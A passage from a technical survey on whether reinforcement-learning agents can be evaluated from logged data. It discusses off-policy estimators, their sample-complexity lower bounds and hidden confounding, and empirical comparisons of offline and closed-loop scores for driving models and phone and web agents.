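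With longer horizons and many states, most state-action pairs never appear in the log, so the fitted function has to generalise. Jiang and Li warn that if the function has the wrong form, the resulting bias is hard to measure from the data, so the analyst again faces the problem of a wrong model.

Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches. They start from a fitted prediction and use importance weights to correct its errors. Working backwards from the end of an episode, the estimate at step t is

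V_DR(t) = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t [r_t + γ V_DR(t+1) − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

Here r_t is the reward, ρ_t is the ratio π/β for that step, Q̂ is the fitted value of taking the logged action and then following the target policy, and V̂ is the fitted value of following the target policy from the start. In the power-plant example, suppose the fitted model still contains the designers' guess and predicts a gain of 5 from a price cut. The 200 low-price days averaged −15, so the prediction was 20 too high. Weighting the errors on those days by 5 and averaging over all 1,000 days gives a correction of −20, and the estimate becomes 5 − 20 = −15.

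If the analyst knows the logging probabilities, the correction keeps the estimate unbiased however bad the fitted model is. If the analyst has to estimate the probabilities too, the estimate still converges to the right answer as long as either the probabilities or the fitted values have the right form, which is why the method is called doubly robust. A good model reduces the variance but doesn't remove its cause, because the weights still multiply from step to step.

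Marginalised importance sampling removes the exponential dependence on the horizon, provided that the recorded state includes everything about the past that affects what happens next. It weights each pair of state and action by how often the target policy would visit that pair compared with how often the pair appears in the log. Suppose the plant has three states and two actions, and its log contains 1,000 episodes of 20 days. If the log covers the six pairs evenly, it has over 3,000 days for each, although probably no episode that matches the target policy from start to finish. Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning*, credit this approach with reducing the dependence to polynomial. Early versions also required a single, known logging policy, but later ones dropped both conditions.

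### Actions and states missing from the log

All these estimators need the log to cover the actions the target policy would take. If the logging policy never takes an action, more data from the same policy will not help. For one-step problems, Li and colleagues proved that if the target policy takes only actions that are missing from the log, and average rewards can be anything from 0 to R, then no method can guarantee a root-mean-square error below R/2, which is what guessing the midpoint would guarantee without any data.

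More data helps when the action is taken rarely rather than never. If the plant cuts its price once in 1,000 days on average, a 1,000-day log has a 37% chance of containing no price cuts, but a 10,000-day log almost certainly contains some.

The log must also contain the target policy's actions in the states where it would take them. Suppose the plant always raises its price for a week after an overload, while the target policy would keep it low. The log may have hundreds of low-price days but none in the week after an overload, when damaged equipment might make another overload more likely. Researchers measure this gap with a concentrability coefficient. For each pair of state and action, they divide how often the policy visits the pair by how often it appears in the data, and the coefficient is the largest of these ratios. If a policy spends 10% of its time in a pair that makes up 0.1%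 of the log, the coefficient is at least 100.

Analysts often try to fill such gaps by assuming a form for the value function. For instance, they may describe each state-action pair by d numerical features and assume that its value is a weighted sum of them. In ordinary prediction problems, a formula like this gives good predictions for new cases if there are enough varied examples to determine the weights.

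Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that offline evaluation can fail badly for sequential decisions. They assume that every policy's value function is exactly linear in d known features and that the data cover all directions of the feature space as evenly as possible. In some such environments, any method still needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples, where H is the number of decisions in an episode, to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with 90% probability.

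One construction has d/2 ordinary states at each step, where d is the number of features, and one special state. All the ordinary states appear in the data, but the special state does not. Its features force its value to be √(d/2) times that of an ordinary state. An ordinary state can lead to the next step's special state, so a tiny difference in the final reward grows by this factor at every step back to the start. With d = 8 and H = 10 steps, the factor is 2 per step, and whether the policy is worth 0 or 1 depends on a difference of 1/1,024 in the average final reward. Each final reward in the data is either +1 or −1, and this noise means that detecting the difference takes on the order of a million samples.

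When H = 1, ordinary linear regression succeeds under the same assumptions with a modest amount of data. Under these assumptions, good coverage of the features is enough for a classifier's single prediction but not for an agent's sequence of decisions.

More data isn't always enough to evaluate a policy that has never run. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett, 2021) covers value functions that are linear in d features, with an infinite horizon and a discount factor γ. When dγ² is above 1, there are cases where the number of samples needed grows exponentially with d, even with the best possible feature coverage. With slightly worse coverage, there are cases where even an infinite amount of data is not enough.

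Choosing the data more carefully may not help either. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Zanette (2020) considers an analyst who has the best dataset that a plan fixed in advance could collect for a class of problems. The analyst also knows the exact reward and transition probabilities at every point in the dataset, as if from infinitely many observations. The horizon is again infinite, and the target policy's value function is linear in d known features. Some problems still require roughly (1/(1 − γ))^d data points. With γ = 0.99 and eleven features, the exact bound is over five million. With fewer points, no method can promise better than even odds of estimating the true value to within 1, on a scale from −1 to 1.

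The difficulty is that a logged step shows how the value of one state relates to the value of the next, but not what either value is. In Zanette's hardest cases, these relations cancel out in the one direction that matters. Zanette shows that an algorithm that chooses each experiment based on earlier results can solve one such family of problems with only d + 1 policies. But that result is about finding the best policy, not evaluating a given one.

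### When good coverage is not enough

Such failures can occur even when the process generating the data covers every state and action a policy could reach. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proves this for environments where no policy visits any state-action pair more than 16 times as often as it appears in the data. The analyst also has two candidate value functions, at least one of which is correct for any given policy. Yet any algorithm with fewer than about S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states, will choose a policy far from the best in some of these environments.

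In this case the data contain too much. They include states that no policy can reach, and these create misleading correlations with the states that matter. A second theorem covers data that come from running actual policies. It requires a number of samples of order

min{ S^(1/3) / (log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ)) }

where C, which must be at least 64, is the limit on the concentrability coefficient. Foster and colleagues state both theorems for learning a good policy, and add that the construction behind the main one extends to evaluating a given policy.

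These bounds are less daunting for small problems. The cube root of the power plant's 9.6 million states is only about 213. An agent that sees black-and-white images of 100 pixels could face 2^100 states, the cube root of which is about ten billion. Both figures leave out the constant in the theorem. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that coverage and a correct list of value functions are enough regardless of the number of states.

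Stronger assumptions restore the guarantees. Wang and colleagues show that fitted values work when the data are close enough to what the target policy would produce. Their error bound includes a factor for the mismatch between the two at each step, and these factors multiply. Over 20 steps, a factor of 1.1 per step compounds to about 6.7, while a factor of 2 compounds to over a million.

The other common assumption is completeness. Roughly, working back one step from any function in the chosen class must give another function in that class. With completeness and good coverage, the number of samples needed no longer grows exponentially with the horizon. But completeness is hard to check, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out that a richer class of functions can violate it more severely. An analyst who chooses a more flexible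 model as a precaution may therefore lose the guarantee.

### Reasons that the log leaves out

Hidden confounding occurs when the logging policy used information that affects the outcome but is missing from the log. Suppose a human operator used to set the plant's price and cut it only on cool days, when few customers had their air conditioning on. Half of all days are cool, with a 1% chance of an overload at the lower price, and half are hot, with a 9% chance. Cutting the price every day would cause an overload on 5% of days and lose 15 a day. But if the log doesn't include the temperature, the analyst won't know that every price cut fell on a cool day, and will find overloads on 1% of low-price days and estimate a gain of 5 a day.

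More data of the same kind only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. The analyst can't detect this problem from the log, as they could a missing action. Half the days have the lower price, so the coverage looks excellent.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives two conditions for using a log to predict what a different policy would cause. The first, consistency, means that the recorded outcome is the outcome of the actions actually taken. The second, sequential exchangeability, roughly means that, given the recorded history, the logger's choices had no further connection to anything that affects the outcome. The operator's log violates the second condition. Nobody can confirm that condition from the log alone, because it depends on what the log omits.

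The analyst could fix the problem by adding temperatures from old weather reports to the data. The plant could also avoid it in future by choosing its price at random and recording the probabilities, since the price would then not depend on the weather.

Without either, the analyst might use proxies for the missing information. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) develops an estimator for logs with hidden states that influenced the logger. It fits two "bridge functions", which use recorded observations to stand in for the hidden state. The bias depends on the product of the errors in the two functions, so it disappears if either function is right. This is an alternative to deployment only if the log contains suitable proxies. For example, electricity use in a neighbouring town might work as a proxy for temperature.

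### Seeing only part of the state

A log can lack part of the state even when the policy that produced it used only recorded information. For example, a transformer in the plant may be wearing out while neither the log nor the old pricing software has any record of its condition. This is partial observability without confounding. Importance sampling remains unbiased because the logging probabilities depend only on recorded information. However, the analyst can no longer treat two episodes as interchangeable once they reach the same recorded state, since the transformer may be in a different condition in each.

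The safest response is to treat the whole history as the state. Jiang and Li work out what this costs. Their theorem covers problems with discrete observations and actions, no discounting and a reward only at the end, in which every different history counts as a different state. For any unbiased estimator, the variance per logged episode is at least

Σ_{t=1}^{H+1} E[ρ_{1:t−1}² Var(V(s_t))]

Here ρ_{1:t−1} is the product of the ratios π/β before step t, and the variance is over what happens next, given the history so far. If there are two actions, the logging policy picks each with equal probability, the target policy is deterministic, and the final reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, then the last term alone is 2^H / 4. At H = 20 this is 262,144, so a standard error of 0.1 would require 26 million episodes.

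A doubly robust estimator with perfect fitted values reaches this bound exactly, so better fitting can't improve on it. More data helps, but the amount needed grows exponentially with the horizon. The bound applies only to unbiased estimators that assume nothing about how histories resemble one another. An analyst who knows that only the last few days matter can do much better.

### Two lanes that look the same

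*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) gives a simple example in which the logging policy visits every hidden state often, but the log still contains very little information about the target policy. An agent moves along a track with two lanes that look identical. At each step it can stay in its lane, take a gate that puts it in lane 0, or take a gate that puts it in lane 1. At the end it receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in lane 0 and 3/4 in lane 1.

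The analyst knows everything about this world except whether the agent ends up in lane 0 or lane 1 if its first action is to continue. The target policy always continues, so its value is either 1/4 or 3/4.

The logging policy picks its first action at random. After that, it continues with probability 2/3 until it has used a gate, and from then on it picks the same gate as last time with probability 2/3. Every action has a probability of at least 1/6 at every step, and from the second step on, the agent is in each lane at least a third of the time. By the usual measures, coverage is good at any horizon.

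But a gate wipes out the effect of the first action. After the agent passes through one, its lane depends only on the last gate, and the rest of the episode looks the same in both versions of the world. The analyst can learn which version is real only from episodes without a gate, which make up (1/3)(2/3)^(H−2) of the log. The best possible method discards the other episodes and checks whether the remaining ones ended more often with a reward of 1 or 0.

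Jajoo calculates how many logged episodes this method needs to get within 1/8 of the true value with 90% probability.

| Horizon | Share of episodes without a gate | Logged episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 7 | 43 |
| 8 | 1 in 34 | 219 |
| 12 | 1 in 173 | 1,110 |
| 16 | 1 in 876 | 5,618 |
| 20 | 1 in 4,434 | 28,441 |
| 24 | 1 in 22,445 | 143,982 |

In simulations with 512 datasets at each horizon, the method failed between 8.6% and 10.2% of the time, in line with the calculation. If the analyst can run the target policy, seven fresh episodes are enough at any horizon. Each log in the table contains a similar number of useful episodes, about 6.4 on average. At horizon 24, analysts need almost 3.5 million logged steps to learn as much as they would from 168 steps of deployment.

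Another of Jajoo's experiments weakens this argument for deployment. If the log also records the agent's lane after the first action, four logged episodes are enough, again at any horizon. Adding that one column to the log is then more useful than running the target policy. The analyst can also anticipate the problem by counting the logged episodes without a gate.

Jajoo designed the example as a worst case, so it doesn't show how often real logs behave this way. It comes from a single-author preprint of September 2026, and Jajoo acknowledges using ChatGPT to develop the arguments and experiments. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, has verified the main proofs, but it can't check whether the two-lane world resembles any real task.

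### When recorded data are enough

Lower bounds like these apply to the hardest cases that a set of assumptions allows, and many practical problems are easier. When there is one decision, a few actions, and logged actions chosen at random with known probabilities, importance sampling and regression both work, and the analyst can compute a confidence interval. With two actions and three decisions, a logging policy that chooses by coin toss matches the target policy on all three decisions in about one episode out of eight.

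Long horizons are manageable too if the number of states is small and the log covers them all. Ren and colleagues study problems where the rules are the same at every step and the total reward is at most 1. They let K be the number of logged episodes and d_m the smallest probability with which any pair of state and action appears in the data. Up to logarithmic factors, fitting a model by simple counting gives an error of about

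√(1 / (K d_m))

The number of episodes needed grows only logarithmically with the horizon. If the rarest state-action pair makes up 1% of the data, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, about 10,000 episodes give an error of 0.1, whether each episode has ten steps or a thousand. So a long horizon alone doesn't make deployment necessary.

The number of episodes needed grows as d_m, the rarest state-action pair's share of the data, shrinks. With 9.6 million states and two actions, that share can be at most one part in 19.2 million, and the same formula gives a requirement of almost two billion episodes. Ren and colleagues extend their result to some problems with linear structure, where the log has to cover only a set of representative pairs, but the analyst has to be right about the structure.

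Jiang and Li tested their doubly robust estimator on mountain car, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. Episodes lasted 100 steps, and the logging policy chose among three actions at random. With 5,000 episodes, the doubly robust estimator had a smaller error than step-wise importance sampling, weighted or unweighted, for all four target policies. In a simulated sailing task, weighted step-wise importance sampling did as well as the doubly robust estimator for two of the four target policies.

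Jiang and Li's third test used records of emails to potential charity donors, with 12 possible actions and 22 steps per episode. Nobody knew how much money the target policies would have raised, so they fitted a simulator to the records and treated its results as the truth. A variant of the doubly robust estimator did best throughout. They chose this variant because their fitted model had almost perfect transition probabilities, which an analyst with real data could not assume.

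Larger benchmark studies by Voloshin and colleagues in 2019 and by Fu and colleagues in 2021 also used simulated tasks, where researchers can run the target policy as often as they like to find its true value. In both studies, no estimator was best on every task. So when estimators give different answers for the same log, the only direct way for an analyst to find out which is right is to run the policy.

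### Deployment or better records

The theorems support the claim that agents must be deployed to be evaluated, but only under certain conditions. If the log lacks the actions or states that matter, or if the logger used unrecorded information, then more of the same data cannot determine a new policy's value. If the state is only partly visible and the horizon is long, enough data would determine the value in theory, but the amount needed may be too large to collect. If the log covers a small, fully recorded set of states and actions were chosen at random, the claim is false, at least for a policy's average reward.

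Even when the existing log is inadequate, it may not be necessary to deploy the target policy. The plant's analyst could get the missing temperatures from a weather service, and Jajoo's analyst needed only one more observation. Random price cuts on a few days would also work, although they are a small deployment of the action in question. The analyst can't get the missing information by analysing the old log more cleverly.

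All the guarantees for recorded data also assume that the environment will respond to the new policy as it did when the log was made. If editors change their headlines to suit a news recommender, no estimator can correct for the change, because a log made before the recommender launched has no such headlines to weight.

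## Experiments comparing scores on recorded data with closed-loop performance

Researchers can measure how much recorded data miss by scoring the same agents both on recorded data and in a closed loop. Most such experiments involve driving, and a few newer ones involve programs that operate phones and websites. In both fields, the usual score on recorded data is an open-loop one that ignores rewards and measures how closely the agent's action in each recorded situation matches an expert's.

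### How small errors compound

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell explained why a score on recorded data can be far too optimistic. Suppose an agent imitates an expert and picks the wrong action in a fraction e = 0.01 of the expert's states, and an episode has T = 100 steps. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the expected number of mistakes per episode would be Te = 1. But a mistake can take the agent to a state that the expert never visited, where it has had no training and is more likely to err again. Ross and Bagnell proved that the expected number of mistakes is at most T²e, which is 100 here.

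A cost of 100 is also the maximum possible in 100 steps, so with these numbers the bound guarantees nothing. An agent that has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and never recovers, has an expected cost of about 37, which is the sum of 1 − 0.99^t over the 100 steps. The quadratic growth is easier to see at lower error rates. With e = 0.0001, the same kind of agent averages about 0.5 wrong steps in a 100-step episode and about 2 in a 200-step episode.

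An agent that recovers from a mistake immediately and an agent that never recovers both score 99% on the expert's recordings. They differ only in what they do after a mistake, and the recordings don't contain the states that follow one.

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Developers first train the agent on the expert's recordings. They then let the agent act, record the states it reaches, and ask the expert for the right action in each. They add the answers to the training data, retrain the agent and repeat. Suppose the agent errs in a share e of the states it reaches over T steps, and an expert taking over after one mistake could limit its cost to u. The expected extra cost then grows with uTe. For T = 100, e = 0.01 and u = 3, that is 3, compared with 100 under the earlier bound.

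States labelled in this way would also make a better test set than the expert's recordings, but collecting them requires letting the agent act in a simulator or in the real environment.

### When the growth is not quadratic

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that quadratic growth is avoidable. Part of the reasoning is simple if neither the expert nor the imitator acts at random. The imitator cannot leave the expert's states until it disagrees with the expert, so if it would agree with the expert throughout 99% of recorded episodes, it will also act as the expert would throughout 99% of its own. At worst, it loses the whole reward in the remaining 1%. They proved that, with a suitable training objective, imitating an expert on a long task can require no more demonstrated episodes than on a short one, if the total reward has a fixed range and the set of candidate policies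 is no more complex for the long task.

This suggests that recordings are better scored by counting the episodes that contain an error than by counting the steps that do. A 1% error rate per step could mean that all the errors fall in 1% of the episodes, or that they are spread at random, in which case 63% of 100-step episodes contain at least one. The recordings already hold the information needed to tell these cases apart, but the per-step average leaves it out.

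An imitator can match an expert's actions exactly when they are discrete, such as clicking a particular button, but not when they are continuous, such as setting a steering angle. Max Simchowitz and colleagues proved in 2025 that with continuous actions, an imitator's closed-loop error can be exponentially larger, as the horizon grows, than its error on the expert's data, even when the environment damps small disturbances. Their result applies to imitators whose action is a smooth, deterministic function of the state. It does not apply to some more complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time.

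### Steering errors and driving in CARLA

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, which Felipe Codevilla and colleagues published in 2018, was one of the first studies to compare offline scores with closed-loop performance across many models. They trained 45 models to steer through the simulated towns of CARLA and tested each at eleven points during training. The models controlled only the steering, while an expert program supplied the throttle and brake. Each closed-loop test consisted of 25 trips to a destination. The offline score was the average squared difference between the model's steering and the expert's.

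In an unfamiliar town, this error had a correlation of 0.39 with the share of trips completed, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The calculation excluded the half of the models with the worst offline scores. Narrowing the range of scores usually lowers a correlation, so 0.39 describes how well the offline score separates fairly good models from one another. The score would probably be better at separating good models from very poor ones.

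Two of the models had about the same prediction error, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The model that crashed made a brief, large steering error in a turn, which had little effect on the average error over a long recording.

Codevilla and colleagues also found that they could have detected much of this without having the model drive, by improving the recordings or the error measure. The correlation rose to 0.54 when they disturbed the expert's steering during recording, so that the footage included recoveries, and to 0.77 when they added footage from two cameras turned 30 degrees to the left and right. Both changes add views from off the expert's path, where an agent ends up after a mistake. With the original footage, they got a correlation of 0.64 by measuring the share of frames in which the steering error was large relative to the correct angle.

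The closed-loop measures didn't fully agree with each other either. The average distance covered towards the destination correlated at only 0.44 with the distance driven between infractions, so a tester who lets the models drive still has to decide what counts as driving well.

Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with a harder test. They ran 82 variants of a driving model called TransFuser in CARLA on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. The models controlled their own speed, and the driving score multiplied the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. One of the measures from 2018 sorts steering into left, straight and right, and counts how often the model picks the wrong one. Its correlation with completed trips had been 0.65, but its correlation with the new driving score was 0.22. The measure based on relative steering error had a correlation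 of 0.56.

They suggest that the old measures had done well because the earlier test was so simple. The measures also had to predict a different outcome, so the two sets of numbers aren't strictly comparable. But the drop from 0.65 to 0.22 is large, and it means developers can't assume that an offline score validated on one set of routes will work on another. To check, they have to run the models in a closed loop again.

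Aich and colleagues propose giving more weight to errors in frames where the model is uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, they run the network several times on the same frame, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measure how much the output varies. An error measure weighted this way correlated at 0.69 with the driving score, compared with 0.61 for the best existing measure. However, they optimised the weights used to combine its parts and do not describe checking the result on a separate set of models, so 0.69 may be too high.

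They also tested the measure on two small physical vehicles. Indoors, a robot faced traffic lights and mechanical toys crossing its path, and the weighted error had the highest correlation with every measure of driving. Outdoors, a remote-controlled car drove along a pedestrian walkway with five turns and three people crossing, and the plain error in steering and throttle predicted the driving score better than the weighted error did. Trials with real physics are rare in this literature, but neither vehicle encountered traffic.

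Aich and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model without any camera input was competitive on a leaderboard of recorded drives. Such a model can score well by predicting that the car will keep moving as it is now, which is usually correct in recordings of calm human driving.

### Models that turn on recorded frames and fail at junctions

Developers now compare driving models mainly on NAVSIM, a benchmark meant to correct such faults. It checks each plan for collisions and for leaving the road, instead of only measuring its distance from the human's path. But each plan lasts four seconds and starts from a recorded frame. A second version adds plans that start from artificial views near where the human driver was four seconds later. Neither version requires a model to act on a view that its own plan produced.

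In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that do well on NAVSIM can make an ordinary right-angle turn. They first selected 2,406 NAVSIM frames in which the human driver turned by at least 30 degrees over the next four seconds. A plan succeeded if it turned at least half as far as the driver did, in the same direction, without hitting anything, leaving the road, going the wrong way or running a red light. Four released models succeeded in 86–95% of cases.

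They then had the same four models drive 269 turns in three simulators (AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM) that reconstruct streets from recordings of real drives. The models passed between 9% and 68% of the turns, depending on the model and the simulator.

| Driver | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| garage | 54% | 41% | 51% |
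| Replay of the human drive | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The two pass rules differ, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the NAVSIM ones. The closed-loop rule is more lenient because it allows running a red light, but it is also stricter because the car has to reach the junction and complete the whole turn. On Odyssey, many failures came from cars that never reached the junction, often because an earlier mistake had ended the drive. But none of the four models passed even half of the turns it did reach.

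Gao and colleagues give several reasons why the recorded frames were so easy. In about half of them, the car is already turning, and the models nearly always continue the turn. The navigation command comes from what the driver went on to do, and gives the correct direction in 97% of the frames. A plan to go straight on at the start of a turn also rarely leaves the road within four seconds. In one frame, the human turned 50 degrees to the right, and a version of garage without route information scored 0.95 out of 1 with a plan to go 4 degrees to the left.

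A better offline test could have caught some of these faults. WA-JEPA, for example, hardly responds to its navigation command. At T-junctions, changing the command from left to right moved the end of its plan by less than one degree. When Gao and colleagues set the command to "straight" on 300 recorded turns, the model still followed the recorded turn on 279 of them. Anyone with the NAVSIM data could have run this check without a simulator.

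DrivoR's fault depends more on its own driving. It responds to the navigation command mainly at low speed. The drivers in the recordings had usually slowed down before they turned, so the recordings rarely show a car entering a turn too fast. In HUGSIM, DrivoR approached the junctions where it missed the turn at a median of 8.6 metres per second, and often drove straight on. When the researchers gave it a false speed of 2 metres per second on 110 missed turns, it turned on 63 and passed 33.

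### A few degrees at the entrance to a turn

The experiments also measured how much worse a model plans in the states it reaches through its own driving. Gao and colleagues counted a plan as wrong if its point two seconds ahead was outside a one-metre-wide corridor around the human's path. Garage's plans were wrong in 2–3% of frames at the recorded positions inside AlpaSim junctions, and in 12% when it drove on from its own positions.

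On HUGSIM, each model drove every turn from eight slightly different starting points. Most models passed from some starting points and failed from others on between 23% and 41% of the turns. Ten metres before the junction, most of the runs that later failed were heading within two degrees of those that passed. The failed runs diverged inside the junction, where the car's heading error grew instead of shrinking.

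To find out whether heading errors cause failures, the researchers rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to turns that each model otherwise passed. Garage then failed 3 of 17 turns, WA-JEPA failed 14 of 44, and a model the researchers trained themselves failed 5 of 27. For each model, only rotations in one direction caused failures, and that direction differed between models. Moving the car 5 cm sideways caused one failure in 176 runs.

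They also did the reverse on turns that the models had failed. They rotated each plan before the car carried it out, to correct the car's heading error relative to the human's path. The median correction was 0.7 degrees on AlpaSim and 1.8 degrees on Odyssey. This rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued 3. The correction is useful only for diagnosis, because there is no human path to measure the error against when a model drives on the road.

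These results only partly fit the theory of compounding error. The models do make more mistakes in states they reach themselves, but they can make them without first drifting far from the recordings. At the first wrong plan in a failing run, the car was typically closer to the human's path than cars usually were on successful runs. A test set of large deviations could therefore miss the small heading errors that matter.

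### What training in a closed loop adds

Gao and colleagues then trained their own model to turn. They started with the lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and changed 5% of that model's parameters, first using recorded human drives and then using DAgger in AlpaSim. In the DAgger stage, a program with access to the map labelled each state the model reached with a path back to the lane.

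The model passed 19% of AlpaSim turns at first, 51% after the stage with recorded drives, and 76% after closed-loop training, which therefore accounts for less than half of the gain. The closed-loop stage also added rules for controlling speed, but removing them made no measurable difference to the turns. Leaving out the states that the model had reached itself lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points in each of the three simulators.

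Training on artificial deviations was a poor substitute for training on the model's own. The researchers pushed the car off its line at junctions, labelled the path back, and continued training the model on those examples. The new version recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a control trained equally long without them. But it was no better than the control at ordinary turns in any of the simulators, and on HUGSIM it was worse by about 17 points. It had learned to rely on the route it was given, which is often inaccurate in Odyssey.

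The trained model also shows that scores on recorded frames can rank models in the wrong order. Its plans succeeded on 84% of the NAVSIM turns, fewer than for any of the four released models. But it passed more turns than any of them on AlpaSim and on Odyssey, where it passed 56%. The AlpaSim result is less surprising because the model had trained there. Its lead on Odyssey comes mostly from reaching junctions that the others didn't. On the 46 Odyssey turns that every model reached, it came fifth of seven, but the differences were too small to be conclusive.

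### Agents that operate phones and websites

A program that uses a phone or a website can often do the next step in several good ways, but a recording contains only the one the demonstrator chose. Steering mostly does not have this problem.

Suppose a user asks an agent to switch a phone to dark mode. The demonstrator opened the settings menu, but searching for "dark mode" would also have worked. Suppose the agent opens the menu 20% of the time, takes another valid action 70% of the time, and does something useless 10% of the time. Its score against the demonstration is 0.2, but its true success rate on this step is 0.9. After more training, it opens the menu 40% of the time, takes another valid action 10%, and does something useless 50%. Its score has doubled to 0.4, but its true success rate has fallen to 0.5.

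Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, a study of how to train such agents, derive a bound that covers both this problem and compounding error:

J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

J is the agent's chance of completing the task, and H is the number of steps. M is its average chance of matching the demonstrated action in the recorded states, and η is its average chance of choosing a different action that is also valid. C is the largest ratio of how often the agent is in some state at a given step to how often that state appears in the recordings. It is similar to the concentrability coefficient in off-policy evaluation. Only M can be measured from the recordings, because they don't show which other actions would have worked.

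If M + η is 0.99 in a ten-step task and C is 1, the agent completes the task at least 90% of the time. But C is usually larger. If every step has its own screen, each screen makes up a tenth of the recordings, and C is 10 even for an agent that behaves exactly like the demonstrator. The bound is then 1 − 10 × 10 × 0.01 = 0, so it has the same quadratic growth as Ross and Bagnell's. The bound also assumes that the agent never reaches a screen missing from the recordings, but an agent that opens the wrong app may soon reach one.

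Recorded data can also contain errors. Yang and colleagues found wrong actions or coordinates in about 20% of the steps in AndroidControl, a dataset of recorded phone tasks, so a perfect agent would have been marked wrong on about a fifth of them. They corrected the labels and used 398 of the steps as their offline test. Their closed-loop test was AndroidWorld, where an agent has up to 20 steps to complete a phone task.

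The two scores had a correlation of 0.76 across versions of two models saved at different points in training. The correlation was 0.89 when training included a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, and 0.63 when it didn't. This agrees with the bound, since a policy that stays close to the demonstrators sees similar screens and makes similar choices. But the versions came from only a few training runs, so they were much more alike than agents from different developers would be.

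Agents with different designs can have the same offline score and very different success rates. One of the models that Yang and colleagues trained, GUI-Libra-3B, got 57.3% of the recorded phone steps right. GPT-4o, with a separate model to locate buttons, got 57.0%. On AndroidWorld, GUI-Libra-3B completed 25.2% of the tasks and the GPT-4o agent 42.6%. Offline scores can also understate the effect of a change. When the researchers trained and ran GUI-Libra-3B without written reasoning, its offline score fell from 55.8% to 48.7%, but its success on AndroidWorld fell by half, from 25.2% to 12.2%. (The 55.8% comes from a separate set of runs.)

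They also tested agents on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites and so counts as a small deployment. Qwen2.5-VL-32B matched 44.9% of the actions in recorded web tasks and completed 13.5% of the tasks on live sites. The GPT-4o agent matched 36.2% and completed 24.3%. Yang and colleagues report both scores for 13 agents, and the correlation calculated from their figures is about 0.73. It drops to about 0.43 without the weakest agent, which did badly on both tests. As with the driving models, the recorded score is useful for spotting a very weak agent but much less useful for choosing between reasonable ones.

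The live results are also uncertain, because running an agent on real websites still requires someone or something to judge whether it succeeded. Two language models judged each task, and the percentages above are the averages of their verdicts. For GUI-Libra-8B, the best of the models trained in the study, the success rate was 19.3% according to one judge and 36.7% according to the other.

### A comparison that only looks relevant

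*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that shop, search for videos or save places for a person wearing a camera. In its "offline" condition, the agent receives the camera's video before it starts. In its "online" condition, the video arrives while the agent works. Both conditions are closed-loop, because the agent operates simulated websites that respond to its actions. Six models completed an average of 64.2% of tasks offline and 63.4% online, but these similar scores are not evidence that tests on recorded data predict closed-loop performance.

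The near-equal averages are therefore not evidence about scores on recorded data. Comparing individual tasks would not help either, because each task ran only once per condition in the main evaluation. If a task succeeded in only one condition, we can't tell whether the cause was the video's timing or chance.

In scoring the benchmark, Chen and colleagues allow for multiple valid actions by checking only the website's final state against every outcome that would satisfy the request. An agent can add tortillas and a spread to a shopping cart in either order, or add the wrong item and later remove it, and still pass. A wrong item stays in the cart until the agent removes it, so the agent has to correct its own mistakes. The video, however, is a recording that moves forward eight seconds at each step whatever the agent does.

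### Finding faults without a real road

Apart from the small vehicles and the live websites, all these closed-loop results come from simulated or test environments, so they are evidence against open-loop scores but not against offline testing as a whole. Without putting a car on the road, Gao and colleagues found that leading driving models couldn't reliably turn at a junction, traced many of the failures to heading errors of a few degrees, and trained a model that did better.

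Simulator results are also less conclusive than the contrast with recorded data makes them seem. Five of the seven models in the turning test had a "home" simulator, where their developers had trained them or reported results. These five passed an average of 64% of the turns there and 36% in the other two simulators. The controller that converts plans into steering also affects the results. When the researchers replaced Odyssey's controller with one like AlpaSim's, their own model passed only 6 of 12 turns that it had previously passed.

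An overall score can hide as much about how models differ in a closed loop as it can on recorded frames. WA-JEPA and garage both scored 0.46 on HUGSIM's full benchmark, although WA-JEPA passed 68% of the turns and garage 51%. Most of the benchmark's scenarios insert extra vehicles, some of which steer towards the car, so the overall score depends mainly on how a model reacts to them. Rankings can also change with the simulator. Of the seven models, WA-JEPA ranked first at turning on HUGSIM but sixth on AlpaSim, and only tests with a real car could show which result is closer to how it would drive on a street.

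## Experiments comparing simulators with real robots

Simulators are easier to check against reality for robot arms than for cars, because an arm that drops a cup does little damage. Researchers can therefore run the same policies in a simulator and on a real robot and compare the results. Several groups have done this since late 2025 and found close agreement, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that researchers can learn little from offline tests about how an agent will perform.

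Most policies in these studies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the marker in the cup", and output movements. The studies usually use the DROID platform, a single robot arm on a portable desk with cameras beside the arm and on its wrist.

### Measuring agreement

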